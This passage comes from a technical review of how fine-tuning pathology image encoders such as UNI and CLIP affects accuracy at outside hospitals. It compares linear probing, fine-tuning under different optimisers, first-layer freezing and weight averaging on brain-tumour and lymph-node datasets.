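How much fine-tuning hurt performance in Vienna depends on the measure. Macro recall was four points lower with fine-tuning than with probing (p < 0.01 in a paired test across the five trained versions), although all five versions were tested on the same Vienna patients. The probed model diagnosed 479 of 698 cases correctly and the fine-tuned model 470, a difference of 1.3 percentage points. The gap was wider on the coarser task, where the probed model got 648 cases right and the fine-tuned model 625.

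The frozen UNI lost 13 points between Hokkaido and Vienna, so fine-tuning did not cause most of the fall. Similar drops also occur in much larger projects. *Hetairos is a histology-based artificial intelligence model* (2026) describes a classifier of 102 brain tumour subtypes that uses Prov-GigaPath's features. Its developers trained it on patients from one hospital in Heidelberg, where its accuracy was 75%, compared with 68% at other centres.

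The older encoders differed from UNI, but less consistently than the abstract of the 2026 journal version suggests. Enda and colleagues write there that conventional models did at least as well with fine-tuning as with probing on both datasets. This fits ViT-L, where the two methods tied on macro recall in Vienna and fine-tuning got more cases right (422 against 407). With CTransPath, however, probing had a higher macro recall in Vienna (p = 0.037) and got nine more cases right, the same lead in cases as with UNI. Fine-tuning was ahead only on the share of patches classified correctly, and the two figures are equal when rounded to two decimals.

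Fine-tuning greatly improved performance in Vienna for only one encoder, ResNet-RS 50, and that comparison is doubtful. The probed version scored 0.36 even on the Japanese slides, far below the 0.83 of a ViT-L trained from random weights. This low score may come from the settings used to train the head.

Excluding ResNet, the advantage of probing over fine-tuning in Vienna grew with the quality of the encoder, from nothing for ViT-L to one point for CTransPath and four for UNI. The distortion theory predicts this order, but three encoders are few, and they also differ in size and training data. The encoder mattered more than the method, as fine-tuned UNI still beat probed CTransPath in Vienna, by 0.71 to 0.69.

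### Where the loss fell

Nearly all of UNI's erosion came from one tumour type.

| Vienna class | Cases | Recall, probed | Recall, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma, IDH-wildtype | 265 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Astrocytoma, IDH-mutant | 151 | 0.59 | 0.34 |
| Oligodendroglioma | 176 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Macro recall is the average over five classes, so the 25-point loss on astrocytoma lowers it by five points. The gains on the other two gliomas raise it by about two, and the remaining point must come from lymphoma, metastasis and rounding. The astrocytoma loss was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but the gains on glioblastoma (p = 0.431) and oligodendroglioma (p = 0.167) were not. The gains also explain why the difference in whole cases was so small, since these two tumours make up almost two thirds of the Vienna cohort.

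The fine-tuned model failed most clearly on diffuse astrocytomas, the slower-growing form. Of 70 with an IDH mutation, it correctly classified 34 and misclassified 24 as oligodendroglioma, while the probed model correctly classified 58.

The probed model made the opposite mistake. It classified 28 of 85 slower-growing oligodendrogliomas and 24 of 91 faster-growing ones as astrocytoma. It also misclassified 33 of 66 IDH-wildtype tumours in the glioblastoma class as astrocytoma, compared with 10 for the fine-tuned model. The probed model thus predicted "astrocytoma" more often, both rightly and wrongly. Some of the change in recall may therefore reflect a shift in the decision boundary between similar tumours rather than worse features. AUROC would help distinguish these explanations, but Enda and colleagues did not report it.

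Both the probed and the fine-tuned model found 57 of the 59 lymphomas, but the fine-tuned model wrongly diagnosed lymphoma in 45 other cases, compared with 26 for the probed model. During an operation, a false diagnosis of lymphoma could lead a surgeon to leave a removable tumour in place, so this difference arguably matters more to patients than the confusion between two gliomas that genetic tests will later tell apart.

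### Ten patches or five hundred

Enda and colleagues repeated the training with at most 10, 25 and 100 patches per case. The number of patients stayed the same, so only the amount of tissue from each patient changed. These are the results for UNI, with macro recall in the first four columns of figures and correct cases in the last two.

| Patches per case | Hokkaido, probed | Hokkaido, fine-tuned | Vienna, probed | Vienna, fine-tuned | Vienna cases correct, probed | Vienna cases correct, fine-tuned |
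|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 493 | 492 |
| 25 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 498 | 476 |
| 100 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 479 | 475 |
| 500 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 479 | 470 |

Using more patches per case raised scores at Hokkaido by about four points but did not help in Vienna. With only 10 patches per case, the probed UNI scored higher in Vienna (0.743) than CTransPath (0.678) and ViT-L (0.636) did after fine-tuning on 500. The general-purpose encoders did benefit from more patches in Vienna, where a ViT-L trained from random weights rose from 0.40 to 0.54 and the fine-tuned ViT-L from 0.59 to 0.64.

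Probably the most practical result in the study for a hospital with a small budget is that a few patches from each of 250 patients were enough to train a head on UNI's features. Adding the remaining tissue improved only the internal score.

The experiment gives weaker evidence about why fine-tuning hurts. The gap between the two methods in Vienna widened from two points of macro recall to four, which fits the idea that more local training does more damage. But fine-tuned UNI lost less than one point (0.008) between 10 and 500 patches, and Prov-GigaPath lost more (0.014) even though its encoder never changed. The probed UNI also classified 14 fewer Vienna cases correctly. Some of the harm from extra local tissue must therefore come through the classification head.

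Using more patches per case also increased the number of weight updates per epoch. With about 200 cases and batches of 50, 10 patches per case give about 40 updates per epoch and 500 give about 2,000. Models with more patches per case could therefore train for up to fifty times as many steps, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more data from that of longer training.

### Overfitting, forgetting and other explanations

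Enda and colleagues attribute the erosion to overfitting. They argue that during fine-tuning UNI adapted quickly to patterns specific to the institution and lost part of its general ability, much as in catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier skills when it learns a new task. Apart from the scores, their main evidence is a two-dimensional map of UNI's features. Before local training, UNI already separated the tumour types in both archives. After fine-tuning, the Hokkaido cases formed much tighter and more distinct clusters, which Enda interprets in the thesis as a visible sign of overfitting.

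The map is weak evidence because it includes training images, which any well-trained model will separate cleanly, and shows only one of the five trained versions. ViT-L also formed clear clusters after fine-tuning, and fine-tuning did not lower its macro recall in Vienna. Heat maps of the image regions that most affected the predictions also suggest that the predictions did not rely on a crude shortcut. In glioblastoma, they highlighted misshapen nuclei and newly grown blood vessels, which pathologists also look for.

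**Stain.** Hokkaido's slides have a vivid pink stain, while Vienna's are bluer and vary more from case to case. The training procedure randomly altered brightness and colour but did not convert the slides to a common stain. Stain differences can reduce the accuracy of even recent models. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a study of soft-tissue tumours, found that the best models' accuracy fell by 6–10% on slides from other institutions' laboratories. Adding a few of those slides to the classifier's training set recovered much of the loss. A new stain also affects the frozen UNI, so stain alone can explain the drop but not the erosion. It could explain the erosion only if fine-tuning made UNI more dependent on Hokkaido's stain, which is a specific form of the overfitting explanation. Enda and colleagues saw no direct link between a Vienna slide's colour and whether the models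 classified it correctly, but they reported no measurements of this.

The Vienna archive's labels follow the WHO's 2016 rules, and the Hokkaido set's follow the 2021 rules. Under the 2016 rules, an IDH-mutant tumour with the most aggressive appearance was a glioblastoma, and an IDH-wildtype tumour with a milder appearance was an astrocytoma. Enda and colleagues moved 34 IDH-mutant glioblastomas to the astrocytoma class and 66 IDH-wildtype astrocytomas to the glioblastoma class, changing 100 of the 698 labels. Some of the 66 may now be labelled wrongly, because under the 2021 rules such a tumour counts as a glioblastoma only if it has certain other genetic changes.

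This problem favoured fine-tuning. The fine-tuned UNI got 38 of those 66 cases right and the probed one got 29. Without those cases, the probed model's lead grows from 9 cases to 18, or 450 against 432 of 632. The largest difference between the methods came from the 70 diffuse IDH-mutant astrocytomas, whose label is the same under both sets of rules. The Vienna IDH labels do not look unreliable either. *Towards A Generalizable Pathology Foundation Model via Unified Knowledge Distillation* (2024) used Vienna slides as external data to test the prediction of IDH1 mutations, and UNI scored between 0.875 and 0.939 on the three measures reported.

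**Disease mix.** Astrocytomas and oligodendrogliomas make up a fifth of the Hokkaido cases and almost half of the Vienna ones. Each training run had only about 20 patients with each tumour, which probably explains much of the poor recall on both under either method. The developers of *Hetairos* observed that an unsure classifier tends to fall back on the classes it met most often in training. That does not seem to explain the erosion here, because when the fine-tuned model got diffuse astrocytomas wrong, it mostly mistook them for oligodendroglioma, the rarest tumour in the Hokkaido set, rather than for common tumours such as glioblastoma. With so few examples, fine-tuning may instead have picked up an incidental difference between the two groups of patients.

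The **learning rate** is the hardest alternative explanation to dismiss. Enda and colleagues used one fixed rate for each method, 0.001 for probing and 0.00001 for fine-tuning the transformer encoders, and report no search over other values. Fine-tuning used its low rate for the head as well. Their optimiser, Adam, changes a weight by at most roughly the learning rate in each step, so a head weight could move by only about 0.01 in the 1,200 or so steps available at 10 patches per case. The head would have stayed close to its random starting values while the encoder did most of the adapting, which is the situation in which the distortion theory predicts damage. LP-FT, or a higher rate for the head, might have reduced or removed the erosion. The equal scores at Hokkaido do not rule out this explanation.

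A direct test for forgetting would be to freeze the fine-tuned encoder, train a new head on some of the Vienna cases, and compare the result with a new head trained on the original UNI. If the two performed equally well, the features would have survived fine-tuning and the problem would lie in the old head. Enda and colleagues did not run this test, nor did they try LP-FT, LoRA or weight interpolation. They recommend LoRA based on *Benchmarking pathology foundation models* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024), where they say it generalised better than either probing or full fine-tuning. Enda and colleagues' code and image patches are public, so other groups could run the missing comparisons on the same patients.

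## Lymph-node patches: the optimiser and the external result

Enda and colleagues fine-tuned UNI with one optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) and one learning rate, so their result may not hold if UNI is fine-tuned differently. In *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD*, Kumar, Shen and colleagues (2022) compared several optimisers on slides of lymph nodes. For CLIP ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer pretrained on captioned web images, internal accuracy was between 99.4% and 99.6% with every optimiser, but external accuracy was 83.2% with one common optimiser and 95.9% with another.

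### The Camelyon17-WILDS benchmark

The slides come from Camelyon17, a competition to find breast cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of benchmarks whose test data differ from the training data in realistic ways, includes a simplified version. It uses 50 slides on which pathologists had outlined the tumours, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. *WILDS* divides the slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each just under a tenth of a millimetre across. A patch counts as tumour if its central 32 by 32 pixels contain any tumour. Half the patches in each split are tumour, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

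| Split | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | three | 30 | 302,436 |
| Internal validation | the same three | the same 30 | 33,560 |
| External validation | a fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
| External test | a fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The developers chose the fifth hospital for testing because its patches looked the most different from the others.

The training data come from three hospitals, so the benchmark tests transfer to a new hospital but is not strictly single-site. The data are still less varied than three hospitals would suggest. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), the three training hospitals used the same scanner, and the two held-out hospitals each used a different one. The 302,436 training patches come from only 30 slides, and Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, a benchmark of pathology models, found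 that each hospital's tumour patches are concentrated in two or three of its slides.

The internal validation patches are easy for a different reason. They come from the same slides as the training patches, and the developers cut a new patch every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches share two thirds of their area. Validation patches can therefore include tissue that also appears in the training patches. The benchmark has no separate internal test set.

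*WILDS* trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, from random weights ten times. With settings chosen by internal accuracy, the network averaged 98.7% internally and 65.8% at the test hospital. With settings chosen by accuracy at the fourth hospital, it averaged 93.2% and 70.3%. The 4.5-point gain at the test hospital could be chance, because accuracy there varied so much across the ten runs (standard deviations of 4.9 and 6.4 points).

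Their next experiment suggests that the test hospital's images are unfamiliar to the model rather than difficult in themselves. Moving one of the hospital's ten slides into the training set raised accuracy on the other nine from 71.0% to 82.9%. The external result also depends on which hospital is held out. In *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), a single DenseNet-121 scored 96.6% internally, 78.7% at one held-out hospital and 67.3% at the other.

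### SGD, AdamW and the first layer

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient of the error on a small batch of images, then subtracts from each weight its gradient times the learning rate. Users usually add momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running sum of recent ones. AdamW also uses recent gradients, but it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. It also shrinks all the weights slightly at each step.

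Suppose one weight has a gradient of 5 at every step and another has a gradient of 1. SGD moves the first weight five times as far as the second. AdamW divides each gradient by its own size, so it moves both weights by the same amount.

This difference matters if some layers have much larger gradients than others. Kumar, Shen and colleagues measured the gradients in each layer of seven pretrained networks before fine-tuning. In the newer designs, the first layer had much larger gradients than the other pretrained layers. In CLIP ViT-B/16, a smaller version of CLIP, they were about five times larger. The first layer of a vision transformer cuts the image into small squares and turns each into a list of numbers. In ViT-B/16 it holds about 0.7% of the weights.

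SGD normally uses one learning rate for the whole network, and a rate high enough to train the other layers changes the first layer too much. Kumar, Shen and colleagues therefore froze the first layer (the first block of layers in convolutional networks) at its pretrained values and ran SGD on the rest. If oversized steps in the first layer were the problem, freezing it should help SGD but add little to AdamW, which already evens out step sizes across layers.

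SGD needs less memory than AdamW. Fine-tuning CLIP ViT-L/14 took 7.1 GB with AdamW, 6.1 GB with SGD, and 4.8 GB with SGD when the first layer was frozen and momentum was turned off.

### The same internal score, different external scores

On the lymph-node patches, Kumar, Shen and colleagues trained each network for three epochs, altering the images only with random horizontal flips. They tried six learning rates per optimiser and used accuracy on the internal validation patches to choose the best one and decide when to stop training. None of the seven networks had been pretrained on pathology data. External accuracy, in per cent, was as follows.

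| Network | Internal range | SGD | AdamW | SGD, first layer frozen | SGD, first layer frozen, no momentum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 99.4–99.5 | 86.8 | 95.7 | 94.3 | 93.3 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.4–99.6 | 83.2 | 95.9 | 96.5 | 96.7 |
| Supervised ViT-B/16 | 99.4–99.6 | 92.6 | 87.9 | 93.7 | 87.5 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 (self-supervised) | 99.4–99.6 | 86.9 | 91.9 | 90.6 | 93.9 |
| ConvNeXt-B (convolutional) | 99.4–99.7 | 83.0 | 89.5 | 88.1 | 96.0 |
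| BiT ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 99.4–99.5 | 90.4 | 92.4 | 95.2 | 95.6 |
| BiT ResNet-101 (convolutional) | 99.3–99.6 | 89.3 | 89.7 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| Average | | 87.5 | 91.9 | 93.4 | 94.1 |

The 28 internal scores differ by at most 0.4 points and the external scores by up to 13.7. CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified 16.8% of external patches when fine-tuned with plain SGD and 3.5% when fine-tuned with SGD and a frozen first layer.

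Internal scores this close to the ceiling cannot show which recipe will fail at another hospital. ConvNeXt scored 99.4% internally both with plain SGD and with the version that froze the first layer and dropped momentum, but externally it scored 83.0% with the first and 96.0% with the second. ConvNeXt with AdamW had the highest internal score, 99.7%, but scored 89.5% externally. Collecting more internal patches of the same kind would not help much, because it would only make the internal scores more precise.

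AdamW was not always the better optimiser. The supervised ViT-B/16, which has the same architecture as the smaller CLIP but learned from labelled photographs, reached 87.9% external accuracy with AdamW and 92.6% with SGD. Its internal accuracy was 99.5% with AdamW and 99.4% with SGD, so choosing the optimiser by internal accuracy would have led to the worse external result.

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Kumar, Shen and colleagues report confidence intervals only for CLIP ViT-B/16, where three runs gave 90% intervals of about ±1.1 points for SGD and ±0.4 for AdamW, so the 8.9-point gap between them is reliable. The supervised ViT's results are harder to trust because dropping momentum alone lowered its score from 93.7% to 87.5%. Freezing the first layer while keeping momentum improved on plain SGD in all seven networks, so that finding is more reliable than any single comparison.

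### Comparison with a frozen encoder

Measuring erosion also requires a linear probe, which Kumar, Shen and colleagues ran only for CLIP ViT-B/16. They also tried gradual unfreezing, which trains only the head at first and unfreezes lower layers later.

| CLIP ViT-B/16 | Internal | External | External difference from linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 96.1 | 92.6 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, SGD | 99.4 | 86.8 | −5.8 |
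| Full fine-tuning, AdamW | 99.5 | 95.7 | +3.1 |
| SGD, first layer frozen | 99.5 | 94.3 | +1.7 |
| Gradual unfreezing | 99.3 | 96.5 | +3.9 |
| LP-FT, SGD | 99.0 | 94.1 | +1.5 |
| LP-FT, AdamW | 99.5 | 95.8 | +3.2 |
| LP-FT, SGD, first layer frozen | 99.4 | 96.0 | +3.4 |

Full fine-tuning with SGD lowered external performance by 5.8 points, as in case C of the invented table, while full fine-tuning with AdamW raised it by 3.1 points, as in case A. Both used the same pretrained model, training images and procedure for choosing the learning rate. The effect of full fine-tuning can depend on the optimiser, so claims about whether it reduces robustness should specify the recipe.

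The same caution applies to UNI's decline in Vienna. Enda and colleagues' learning rate is within the range that Kumar, Shen and colleagues searched for AdamW, but a search might have led them to a different value.

LP-FT raised external accuracy by 7.3 points with SGD but by only 0.1 with AdamW. A study that compared LP-FT only with plain SGD would therefore make it look essential, even though switching to AdamW was enough on these patches.

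Giving the first layer a learning rate five times lower than the rest, without freezing it, worked about as well and raised SGD's external score from 86.8% to 95.7%. Removing momentum from plain SGD lowered the score to 84.3%, and adding weight decay lowered it to 85.6%, so neither momentum nor weight decay explains AdamW's advantage.

CLIP ViT-L/14 had the most striking gap between optimisers. Its 83.2% with SGD probably counts as erosion, since the smaller CLIP scored 92.6% with a linear probe, but this is uncertain without a linear-probe result for ViT-L/14 itself.

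### Why freezing the first layer helps

The explanation based on oversized gradients fits the lymph-node patches less well than it fits the average over the study's five datasets, which also included animals, birds, sketches and satellite images.

The two BiT ResNets are older designs whose first layers did not have unusually large gradients. Averaged over all five datasets, SGD and AdamW worked about equally well for them. On the lymph-node patches, though, freezing the first block raised SGD's external score by 4.8 points for one model and 6.2 for the other.

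Freezing also helped AdamW on these patches, although AdamW already limits the first layer's steps. It improved external accuracy in six of the seven networks and raised the average from 91.9% to 93.7%. BiT ResNet-101 gained most, rising from 89.7% to 95.0%. The supervised ViT rose from 87.9% to 93.0%, which removed AdamW's disadvantage relative to SGD on that network. Across all five datasets the gain was only half a percentage point, and Kumar, Shen and colleagues concluded that freezing has no independent benefit when added to AdamW.

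To find out why the first-layer gradients are large in the newer networks, they pretrained a ResNet-50 once with SGD and once with AdamW. Only the network pretrained with AdamW had large first-layer gradients. Averaged over the five datasets, that network did 1.3 points better when fine-tuned with AdamW than with SGD, while the one pretrained with SGD did about equally well with either. They concluded that a mismatch between the pretraining and fine-tuning optimisers is the main cause of SGD's poor results. The pattern was reversed on the lymph-node patches, where the network pretrained with SGD gained 6.3 points from fine-tuning with AdamW (88.3% to 94.6%) and the one pretrained with AdamW gained nothing (86.6% with both).

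A plausible alternative explanation is that early layers respond to colour and fine texture, which a new stain or scanner changes most. Freezing these layers would stop the network from tuning its colour processing to the one scanner that the three training hospitals shared, whichever optimiser was used. Kumar, Shen and colleagues did not test this. One test would be to repeat the comparison with random colour changes during training. If the explanation is right, freezing the first layer should then matter less.

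### Training at one hospital

Other researchers have used the same slides to train on one hospital at a time. *WILDS* cites one such earlier study, which found that altering the stain colours during training could close the gap between internal and external accuracy.

*MorphGen* (2025) describes a similar experiment with larger patches (512 by 512 pixels). The researchers trained on each of the five centres in turn and tested on the others. Ordinary training on the labels gave these external accuracies, in per cent, without and with strong random changes to colour, contrast, size and orientation.

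| Training centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random changes | 72.8 | 65.9 | 64.1 | 55.0 | 53.8 | 62.4 |
| With random changes | 93.1 | 78.9 | 89.3 | 74.8 | 91.3 | 85.5 |

Random changes to the images added 23 points on average and 37.5 for centre 4. The researchers' own method, which also trains the network to attend to the shape and arrangement of cell nuclei, averaged 95.4% even without these changes. The gain from the random changes was larger than the largest effect of the optimiser in Kumar, Shen and colleagues' results, although the networks and patches differ.

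Scanner type alone doesn't explain the pattern. Centres 0, 3 and 4, which *Evidence Field for Histopathology* (2026) lists as the *WILDS* training hospitals, share a scanner type, so a model trained at any of them is tested partly on images from the same type of scanner. Yet without random changes, training at centres 3 and 4 gave the worst results. Differences in staining and patients must also matter, as must the small number of annotated slides per centre.

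The *MorphGen* comparison has no frozen encoder, so it cannot show whether updating the weights caused any of these losses. Koyun's benchmark covers only frozen encoders, with a linear head trained on 14,000 patches from one hospital and tested at another, for all 20 ordered pairs of five hospitals. Average external AUROC ranged from 0.885 for CLIP to 0.996 for Virchow2, a pathology model pretrained on 3.1 million slides. UNI averaged 0.994 across training sets of different sizes.

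A fine-tuned Virchow2 could gain at most 0.004 in AUROC on these pairs but could lose much more, so the benchmark can now detect harm from fine-tuning the best pathology models but hardly any benefit. A high AUROC also doesn't guarantee well-calibrated probabilities. When Koyun adjusted the probabilities with temperature scaling fitted at the training hospital, calibration at the other hospital became worse in 16% of cases.

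Fine-tuning can also target differences between sites directly. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) adapts seven pathology encoders with LoRA, adding trainable weights equal to 2.7–4.4% of each encoder's size. Judging by the title, the aim is to make the encoders less sensitive to stain and scanner, whereas fine-tuning on one hospital's tumour labels does not train for this.

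The most useful missing experiment would combine Koyun's design with that of Kumar, Shen and colleagues. It would fine-tune a model such as UNI or Virchow2 on data from one of the five hospitals, using several optimisers, with and without a frozen first layer, and compare each version with a linear probe at the other four. The 2022 results come from networks pretrained on everyday images. Their frozen features were a weaker starting point for tissue, so fine-tuning had more room to improve on them than it would with a current pathology model.

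## Averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights

Weight interpolation averages the pretrained and fine-tuned models after training, so unlike changing the optimiser or freezing the first layer, it doesn't alter how a hospital fine-tunes its model. It sets each weight to (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is the weight before fine-tuning and θ₁ is the weight after. If a weight was 0.20 before and 0.30 after, α = 0.5 gives 0.25. Setting α = 0 returns the pretrained model and α = 1 the fine-tuned one. The result is a single network of the same size, so it takes no more compute to run than either.

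The best-known version, WiSE-FT, grew out of work on CLIP, which can classify images without fine-tuning. CLIP has separate encoders for images and text. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and CLIP assigns each image to the class whose caption features best match the image's. The caption features serve as the classification head, so the pretrained model in the average is already a complete classifier. Most medical encoders, including UNI, come without such a head.

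### Why averaging two networks can work

Averaging the weights of two good networks often gives a useless one. Suppose one network computes the features x₁ and x₂, in that order, and its head has weights 1 and −1, so the output is x₁ − x₂. A second network computes the same features in the opposite order and has head weights −1 and 1. The two networks give the same output for every image. In their average, both features become (x₁ + x₂)/2 and both head weights become 0, so the output is always 0. According to Wortsman and colleagues, the average of two networks trained from separate random starts does no better than guessing.

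A fine-tuned network starts from the pretrained weights and usually stays near them, so its features tend to stay in the same positions in the network. The two-input example from the discussion of feature distortion illustrates the effect of averaging in this case. The correct answer is 1 for both the home patient and the external patient.

| Model | v | b₁ | b₂ | Home patient | External patient |
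|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Average of these two (α = 0.5) | 0.893 | 1.136 | 1 | 1.014 | 0.893 |
| Pretrained encoder, untrained head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of fine-tuned and untrained (α = 0.5) | 0.393 | 1.136 | 1 | 0.446 | 0.393 |

Averaging the fine-tuned model with the linearly probed one reduces the error on the external patient from 0.214 to 0.107 and adds an error of only 0.014 at the training site. The added error is small because v times b₁ is 1 in both models and stays close to 1 halfway between them, even though the fine-tuned model has a lower v and a higher b₁. The linear probe alone does even better in this example, which assumes perfect pretrained features. Averaging is worth doing only when fine-tuning has also learned something useful. Averaging with the untrained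 head makes both predictions much worse, even though the encoder is the same as in the linearly probed model.

Wortsman and colleagues found that real networks can behave like the good case. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and on five shifted versions of it, the averaged model was at least as accurate at every α as the α-weighted average of the pretrained and fine-tuned models' accuracies. At some values of α it was more accurate than either model. They also studied the simpler case where only the head differs, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the outputs. The pretrained model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned model on familiar ones, so when they disagreed, the averaged prediction tended to follow the better model.

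*Model Stock* (2024) offers a different explanation, that the weights from repeated fine-tuning runs scatter around a centre and interpolation moves a model closer to it. The two explanations are compatible, but neither can be used to predict whether averaging will work on a particular medical task.

### Results on everyday photographs

The original experiment fine-tuned a large CLIP model on ImageNet. These are the accuracies in per cent.

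| CLIP ViT-L/14 | ImageNet | Average of five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, caption head | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Frozen encoder, trained head | 85.2 | 72.6 |
| Full fine-tuning | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |

Full fine-tuning lowered accuracy on the shifted images, and averaging more than recovered the loss without reducing accuracy on ImageNet. The researchers recommended α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the task. Choosing the best α for each test set added another half point on the shifted images, but this requires labels from that set.

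Averaging helped even when the pretrained model had low accuracy. CLIP's accuracy before fine-tuning was under 30% on satellite images and on wildlife photographs from camera traps, yet averaging beat the fine-tuned model on the shifted images by 3.5 and 6.2 points, respectively. The wildlife set has 182 species, though, so an accuracy well below 30% can still be far better than guessing.

A related method averages the weights of several fine-tuned models. In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a smaller CLIP on ImageNet 72 times with different learning rates, training lengths and image alterations. Developers normally keep only the model with the best validation score. A uniform soup averages all the fine-tuned models. A greedy soup starts with the best model and tries adding the others in order of validation accuracy, keeping each one only if the average's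 validation accuracy does not fall.

The best single model scored 80.4% on ImageNet and 47.8% on the shifted sets. The uniform soup scored 80.0% and 51.5%, and the greedy soup 81.0% and 50.8%. The second-best single model was only half a point behind the best on ImageNet but four points behind on the shifted sets, so choosing one model by its internal score is risky. Soups partly avoid this risk, but they require training dozens of models.

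### Lymph-node patches with fewer labels

Few hospitals have as many labels as ImageNet. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) tested LP-FT, WiSE-FT and greedy soups of nine models on Camelyon17 with 3,000, 15,000, 30,000 and all 302,436 training patches. They chose the settings by internal accuracy and measured external accuracy at the fourth hospital, not at the fifth, whose images look less like the training images.

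They used CLIP and two self-supervised models pretrained on ImageNet, MSN and DINO. All three encoders have the ViT-B/16 architecture, and none was pretrained on pathology images. CLIP's average accuracies over two runs, in per cent, were as follows.

| Training patches | "WiSE-FT", internal | "WiSE-FT", external | LP-FT, internal | LP-FT, external | Soup, internal | Soup, external |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
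| 3,000 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 80.8 | 75.7 | 76.2 |
| 15,000 | 89.3 | 86.8 | 81.3 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 78.7 |
| 30,000 | 91.0 | 87.8 | 76.1 | 71.0 | 81.0 | 81.0 |
| 302,436 | 99.5 | 94.4 | 99.2 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 89.6 |

WiSE-FT ranked first at every training set size, and Singh and colleagues report that it was the only method that improved robustness at all of them. However, they measured improvement against MSN, a different pretrained model. A frozen CLIP with a trained head is a better baseline for judging whether fine-tuning reduced robustness. Over the three smaller training sets, it averaged 77.3% on external data, close to LP-FT (76.2%) and the soups (78.6%).

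LP-FT's scores are hard to interpret. Its internal accuracy fell from 87.6% to 76.1% as the training set grew tenfold, which suggests a problem with the training settings or the choice of patches. External accuracy also varied widely between the two runs on 3,000 patches, with a standard deviation of 6.6 points.

### The winning average was not an average

WiSE-FT's lead on these patches is easy to misread because the reported model doesn't always use averaged weights. Singh and colleagues tried three values of α and kept the one with the highest internal accuracy. With CLIP that was α = 1, which is the fine-tuned model with no averaging. An appendix has the results for all three values.

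| α | Internal, all patches | External, all patches | Internal, mean of smaller sets | External, mean of smaller sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (pretrained CLIP) | 50.5 | 51.6 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| 0.5 | 75.7 | 70.6 | 61.3 | 60.0 |
| 1 (fine-tuned CLIP) | 99.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 87.7 |

Half the patches contain tumour, so pretrained CLIP was barely better than chance. Its classification head was built from the captions "a photo of a normal patch" and "a photo of a tumor patch", which evidently do not separate the two kinds of tissue. Averaging its weights with the fine-tuned weights lowered external accuracy by 24 points with all the patches and by 28 points with the smaller sets. Unlike on ImageNet, the averaged model's external accuracy was also below the weighted average of the two models' accuracies, which was 72.9% with all the patches and 69.6% with the smaller sets.

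Full fine-tuning from the caption head was therefore the method that helped in every regime. It beat the frozen CLIP with a trained head by 10.4 points externally over the smaller training sets, so it improved external performance rather than eroding it. For CLIP, the experiment does not support averaging weights at hospitals with few labels, though a reader who saw only the label "WiSE-FT" could conclude that it does. Singh and colleagues tested only three values of α and did not try a light average, with α at 0.8 or 0.9, which might have beaten the fine-tuned model.

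CLIP's head was more of a problem than its encoder. Training a head on top of the frozen encoder raised accuracy at the outside hospital from 51.6% to 77.3%. The last two rows of the two-input example show the same situation, with usable features but an unusable head. Interpolation therefore needs a pretrained model that already does the task at least well above chance. If the pretrained model has no working head, a linearly probed version can replace it, provided that fine-tuning starts from that same head.

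### A linearly probed stand-in

MSN and DINO have no text encoder, so for these models Singh and colleagues trained a head on the frozen encoder, fine-tuned the whole model from there, and averaged the weights of the two models with α = 0.5. Their reference was a frozen encoder with a trained head for the three smaller sets, but a fully fine-tuned model for the full set. The external accuracies for DINO below are calculated from the reference scores and the reported differences.

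| Training patches | Reference | LP-FT | Average of linear probe and LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 86.4 (frozen) | 85.4 | 85.7 |
| 15,000 | 83.9 (frozen) | 79.5 | 81.6 |
| 30,000 | 82.7 (frozen) | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| 302,436 | 81.8 (fully fine-tuned) | 90.4 | 92.0 |

With the smaller sets, LP-FT lowered DINO's performance at the outside hospital by 1.0 to 4.4 points. Averaging always recovered part of the loss, about half at 15,000 patches but little at 30,000. Part of the gap may exist because the frozen models had a different kind of head, which scores features by their angle to each class, and Singh and colleagues trained it with random crops and colour changes.

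Frozen DINO with 3,000 labelled patches also did better at the outside hospital than DINO fully fine-tuned on a hundred times as many (86.4% against 81.8%). The full fine-tuning used SGD, which Kumar, Shen and colleagues found did badly on these patches with several networks, so the large gains for LP-FT and averaging in the last row are partly due to a weak baseline.

For MSN, averaging helped most with the full set, where external accuracy was 80.1% after full fine-tuning, 87.6% after LP-FT, 91.8% with a soup and 92.8% after averaging. LP-FT, averaging and soups all did 2 to 3 points worse than frozen MSN with 15,000 patches, but about 1 to 3 points better with 3,000 and 30,000.

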